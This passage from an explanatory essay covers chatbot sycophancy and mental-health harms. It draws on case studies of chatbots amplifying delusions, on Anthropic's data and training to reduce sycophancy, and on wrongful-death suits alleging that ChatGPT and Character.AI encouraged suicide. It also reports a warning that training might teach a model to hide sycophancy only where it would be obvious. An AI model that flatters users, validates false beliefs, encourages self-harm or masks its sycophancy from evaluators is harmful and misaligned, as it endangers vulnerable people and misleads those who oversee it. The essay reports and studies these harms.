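In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot amplified distorted beliefs that the patient already held. In only three did it appear to set off symptoms in someone who had none. This is close to Gruber's distinction between feeding delusions and causing them, and it makes Brooks look unusual. But amplification can do serious harm, particularly early in an illness. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis. Lee reports the same for three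 of 17 patients (17.6%) with psychosis who used chatbots for everyday purposes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups are small and doctors may ask more questions about a patient's habits during a first episode.

An earlier study of the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness also found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026).

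One case report describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed delusions while using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. In another, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a drug brought on the psychosis and the chatbot's replies supported the patient's false beliefs. The same report cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. Like OpenAI's figure for suicidal conversations, this estimate does not show how many of these cases ChatGPT caused.

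Figures like these are easy to misread. In *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims, describes how readers of an Anthropic paper took it to mean that one in 1,500 chatbot interactions ends in a psychotic break. The chart they relied on classified the AI's replies, for example as validating questionable beliefs, and did not count psychotic breaks.

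### Can training remove the fault?

Marcus generally attributes such harms to chatbots being unreliable and not understanding human psychology. If that is the main cause, retraining may suppress some failures, but others will keep appearing. In his June 2025 essay, he saw almost no hope of taming LLMs and wanted developers to build alternatives that follow instructions better. OpenAI's explanation gives more reason for hope, because if a reward made the model more sycophantic, a better reward should make it less so.

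The April episode supports OpenAI's explanation, at least for how sycophantic a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably with the same grasp of psychology, behaved differently enough for users to notice within days. Size seems to matter less. The researcher behind psychosis-bench, which tested eight models on sixteen twelve-turn scenarios, says that bigger models are not necessarily less sycophantic. Marcus could accept all of this. He quotes Batista and Griffiths, who write that systems trained to be helpful may come to favour whatever validates the user.

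Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that training can help. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automated grader found signs of sycophancy, such as giving way when challenged or praising ideas beyond their merit, in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also sycophantic more often when people pushed back (18%) than when they did not (9%).

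Anthropic then built artificial conversations around the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to be sycophantic, and used them to train its next models. It tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, with the older replies presented as their own. This makes the test harder because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. A Claude model graded the responses, although staff checked a small subset of its decisions.

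Measured rates of sycophancy could also fall while less obvious sycophancy remains. Adler warned in 2025 that a company trying to train sycophancy away might instead teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it’ll be obvious". Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that small improvements were possible, but that fully addressing the problem would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

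The fault had not gone by August 2026, when researchers published a test of nine chatbots in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated 810 conversations with users who had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis and mania. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the chatbots could still reinforce harmful patterns of thought, even though no conversation lasted more than ten turns. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, suggests one reason why reducing sycophancy may not be enough: delusions may grow when sycophancy combines with chatbots' tendency to adopt a user's language and tailor replies to that person. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

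Developers also can't simply train chatbots to disagree. Caulfield points out that information technology often has to take people at their word to work at all. A good chatbot therefore has to judge when to trust a user's account, and Marcus's doubts about LLMs' understanding matter most for this judgement. In an example from Anthropic, someone asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how often the model does this well, but it involves the sort of judgement Marcus thinks LLMs cannot reliably make.

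## Lawsuits over users' deaths and Marcus's demands for accountability

By January 2026, Wikipedia had a list of deaths associated with chatbots. Marcus cited it that month in a short essay, *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, arguing that his 2022 forecast had come true and that things were getting worse. He was particularly concerned about children, and increasingly convinced that generative AI was, on balance, "not a step forward for humanity".

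Marcus contrasted one of the deaths with a post that Sam Altman wrote on X on 14 October 2025. Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to be careful about mental health, that it had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that it would relax the restrictions in most cases. Two weeks later Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old ChatGPT user, took his own life. The timing is embarrassing for Altman, but a single death doesn't disprove his claim, because OpenAI could have reduced the danger without eliminating it. The looser rules probably played no part in the death, because Altman had announced them for the following weeks and months.

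The essay also names two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. All three families filed wrongful death suits, which are civil claims that a defendant's fault caused a death.

### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by lawyers for the family, calls it the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. The family alleges that Setzer's compulsive use of the app deprived him of sleep and isolated him, that its characters sent him romantic messages, and that no meaningful safeguard took effect when he wrote about suicide. They also allege that a character urged him to "come home" to her just before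 he died.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive its chatbots' output. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid legal claim. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including some against Google. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

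Tech Justice Law describes this as a conclusion that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. Conway's wording was more cautious and left the company free to raise the argument again once there was evidence to consider.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without making the terms public. In a settlement, one side gives up its claims, usually for money, and no judge or jury weighs the evidence. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but also because a trial would be expensive, would expose its internal documents or might set a bad precedent. A family may settle because it could lose or cannot face years of litigation. The settlement therefore does not establish what caused Setzer's death. It also ended the case before a higher court could rule on the free-speech question.

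### Adam Raine and Austin Gordon

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and given him instructions. They also argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

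On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. This supports the family's account of how a chatbot can fail, but doesn't show that this failure caused Adam's death. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms, that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, though a chatbot can recommend help many times and still undermine that advice in its later replies.

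Gordon's mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) reports that she blames "excessive sycophancy", humanlike features and a memory that carried personal details from one conversation to the next. In February 2024, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it answered that it appreciated him. By 2025, when the model was GPT-4o, it answered that it loved him too. The difference may be due to the new model or to the many intimate conversations he had had with ChatGPT by then.

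Marcus quoted a report that Gordon "had tried to resist ChatGPT's alleged encouragement to take his life". The logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the family's lawyers chose which parts to put in the complaint. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT's replies amounted to encouragement or contributed to the death. OpenAI said at the time that it was reviewing the filing.

### What the courts have still to decide

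Both cases are now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco, where one judge will handle the suits together before trial (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Another plaintiff is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits at the start of February. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

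Not all of the lawsuits concern deaths. Marcus wrote in his January essay that OpenAI faced at least eight wrongful death suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the original motion to coordinate eight cases, five of which were wrongful death suits. A December 2025 suit over a murder-suicide and Gray's own suit bring the total to seven, so Marcus's figure was about right.

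A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. If it is, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service. If it is a service, the families would generally have to prove negligence, meaning that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The families reply that OpenAI deliberately put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this is a design defect.

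Either way, they must prove causation. A California jury would ask whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. The conduct need not be the only factor, but it usually doesn't count as substantial if the person would have died anyway. The jury only has to find causation more likely than not, so a family could win even if Marcus is right that nobody can fully establish what caused such a death.

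State governments have brought lawsuits that depend less on individual deaths. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states cite suicides and delusions as examples of harm, and treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. To win on the main charge, they would mainly have to show that the company misled people, which is easier to prove from documents than someone's state of mind before a suicide.

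### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and anyone with an unresolved claim has to seek payment alongside its other creditors.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer of its consumer platform, for more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and for certain legal claims. A court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the app will keep running. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of earlier claims, so the new owner would probably not be liable for deaths before the sale.

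The platform includes its users' conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company says it will transfer no accounts or data of users under 18. It can keep that promise only for users it knows to be minors, and children often lie about their age online.

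### What Marcus has asked for

Marcus's demands about vulnerable users have been few and fairly modest. In February 2023, after the change to Replika, he wanted Congress to take note. That April, after the Belgian death, he urged caution about vulnerable patients and unaccompanied minors.

Marcus testified beside Sam Altman before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said that a chatbot seemed to have played a role in a person's decision to take their own life. He also described one that had advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. But he proposed only general measures. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs, and an agency that could monitor AI systems after release and recall them.

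His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) is similarly broad. In it, he argues for holding companies liable for the harm their systems cause, oversight by independent experts and a dedicated AI agency, along with privacy, data rights and much else. He told Tech Policy Press in an interview about the book, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that he had long written only about the science and had become more interested in the politics and the people behind it.

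Of Marcus's demands, liability and a review before release bear most directly on the deaths. The families are already suing under existing law, and they would need new legislation mainly if the courts accept that ChatGPT is a service or that its output is protected speech. A review could help only if it measured the right things, which OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did not.

In May 2026 Marcus co-wrote an article in Fortune about AI bills, but by September he had given up on the government. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he recalled that the senators in 2023 had really seemed to want to do something, but that "nothing substantial has been put to a vote". He called for a public boycott, and for a pause in building or at least deploying AI that nobody can trust. He stressed the dangers of pathogens, wars and attacks on critical infrastructure. He distrusts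 the technology because LLMs are unpredictable, the same reason he gave after the Belgian death, but the boycott is part of his general programme and not a remedy for harm to vulnerable users.

In his latest overall judgement, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (24 October 2026), Marcus wrote that it was "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI had on the whole been "a net detriment to society". His list of harms covers deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, hacking and the use of artists' work without permission, but leaves out suicides, delusions and companion apps. The list is short, and he hasn't withdrawn what he wrote about them, but the omission fits his view in April 2023 that several other harms would probably damage society more.

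### Laws on companion chatbots

Some states have gone further than Marcus's specific requests. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

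California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires operators to have a suicide protocol and publish it. When operators know a user is a minor, they must take steps to keep sexually explicit material from the user and send a reminder every three hours to take a break. They must start reporting their crisis referrals to the state in July 2027. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Both laws came too late to cover the deaths of Setzer, Raine and Gordon, so their families relied on older, more general law.

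Neither law requires a test before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, evaluate their chatbots for it and publish the results. The proposal is close to the review Marcus asked for in 2023, but it is limited to children.

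The state laws also set few rules for how a chatbot should behave over weeks of conversation. A company could have a protocol, send every reminder and still offer a bot that agrees with whatever a user believes. A reminder that ChatGPT was not human would have done little to help Brooks, because he believed in his formula. The laws do not require a company to warn adults before it changes a companion they depend on, as Luka changed Replika.

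The laws' definitions may leave another gap. New York's law covers systems that remember past interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers those capable of meeting a user's social needs. Raine and Gordon used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that fits California's definition more easily than New York's.

### Free speech, lonely users and age checks

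Free speech is a serious objection to lawsuits in which the alleged harm comes from ideas. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are ordinary terms in ancient philosophy, and no court would hold a library liable for lending a teenager books by the Stoics. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a young man who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne, because the First Amendment protected the songs.

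The families respond that they are suing over the design of a product. Conway accepted a version of this argument in the Setzer case, allowing product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to sycophancy, which results from design choices but appears only in the words a chatbot produces. Marcus's January essay doesn't address the objection. His earlier point that people become intimate with chatbots could help the families, but it doesn't help a court separate design from speech.

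Strict rules could also deprive lonely people of company they value. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. Marcus's proposals of April 2023 largely avoid this objection, because they were narrow and he wanted the limit on minors only until chatbots became more reliable. The objection does apply to his boycott, since anyone who joined would also have to give up a companion.

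Any rule for minors also depends on knowing who is a minor. Luka introduced age checks for Replika, but Italy's regulator found them deficient. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that strict checks on the best-known apps may drive teenagers to apps with fewer safeguards. Even accurate checks help only if the version for teenagers is safe. The group cites an October 2026 assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Age limits also do not protect adults such as Gordon, who was 40, and the Belgian man, who was in his thirties.
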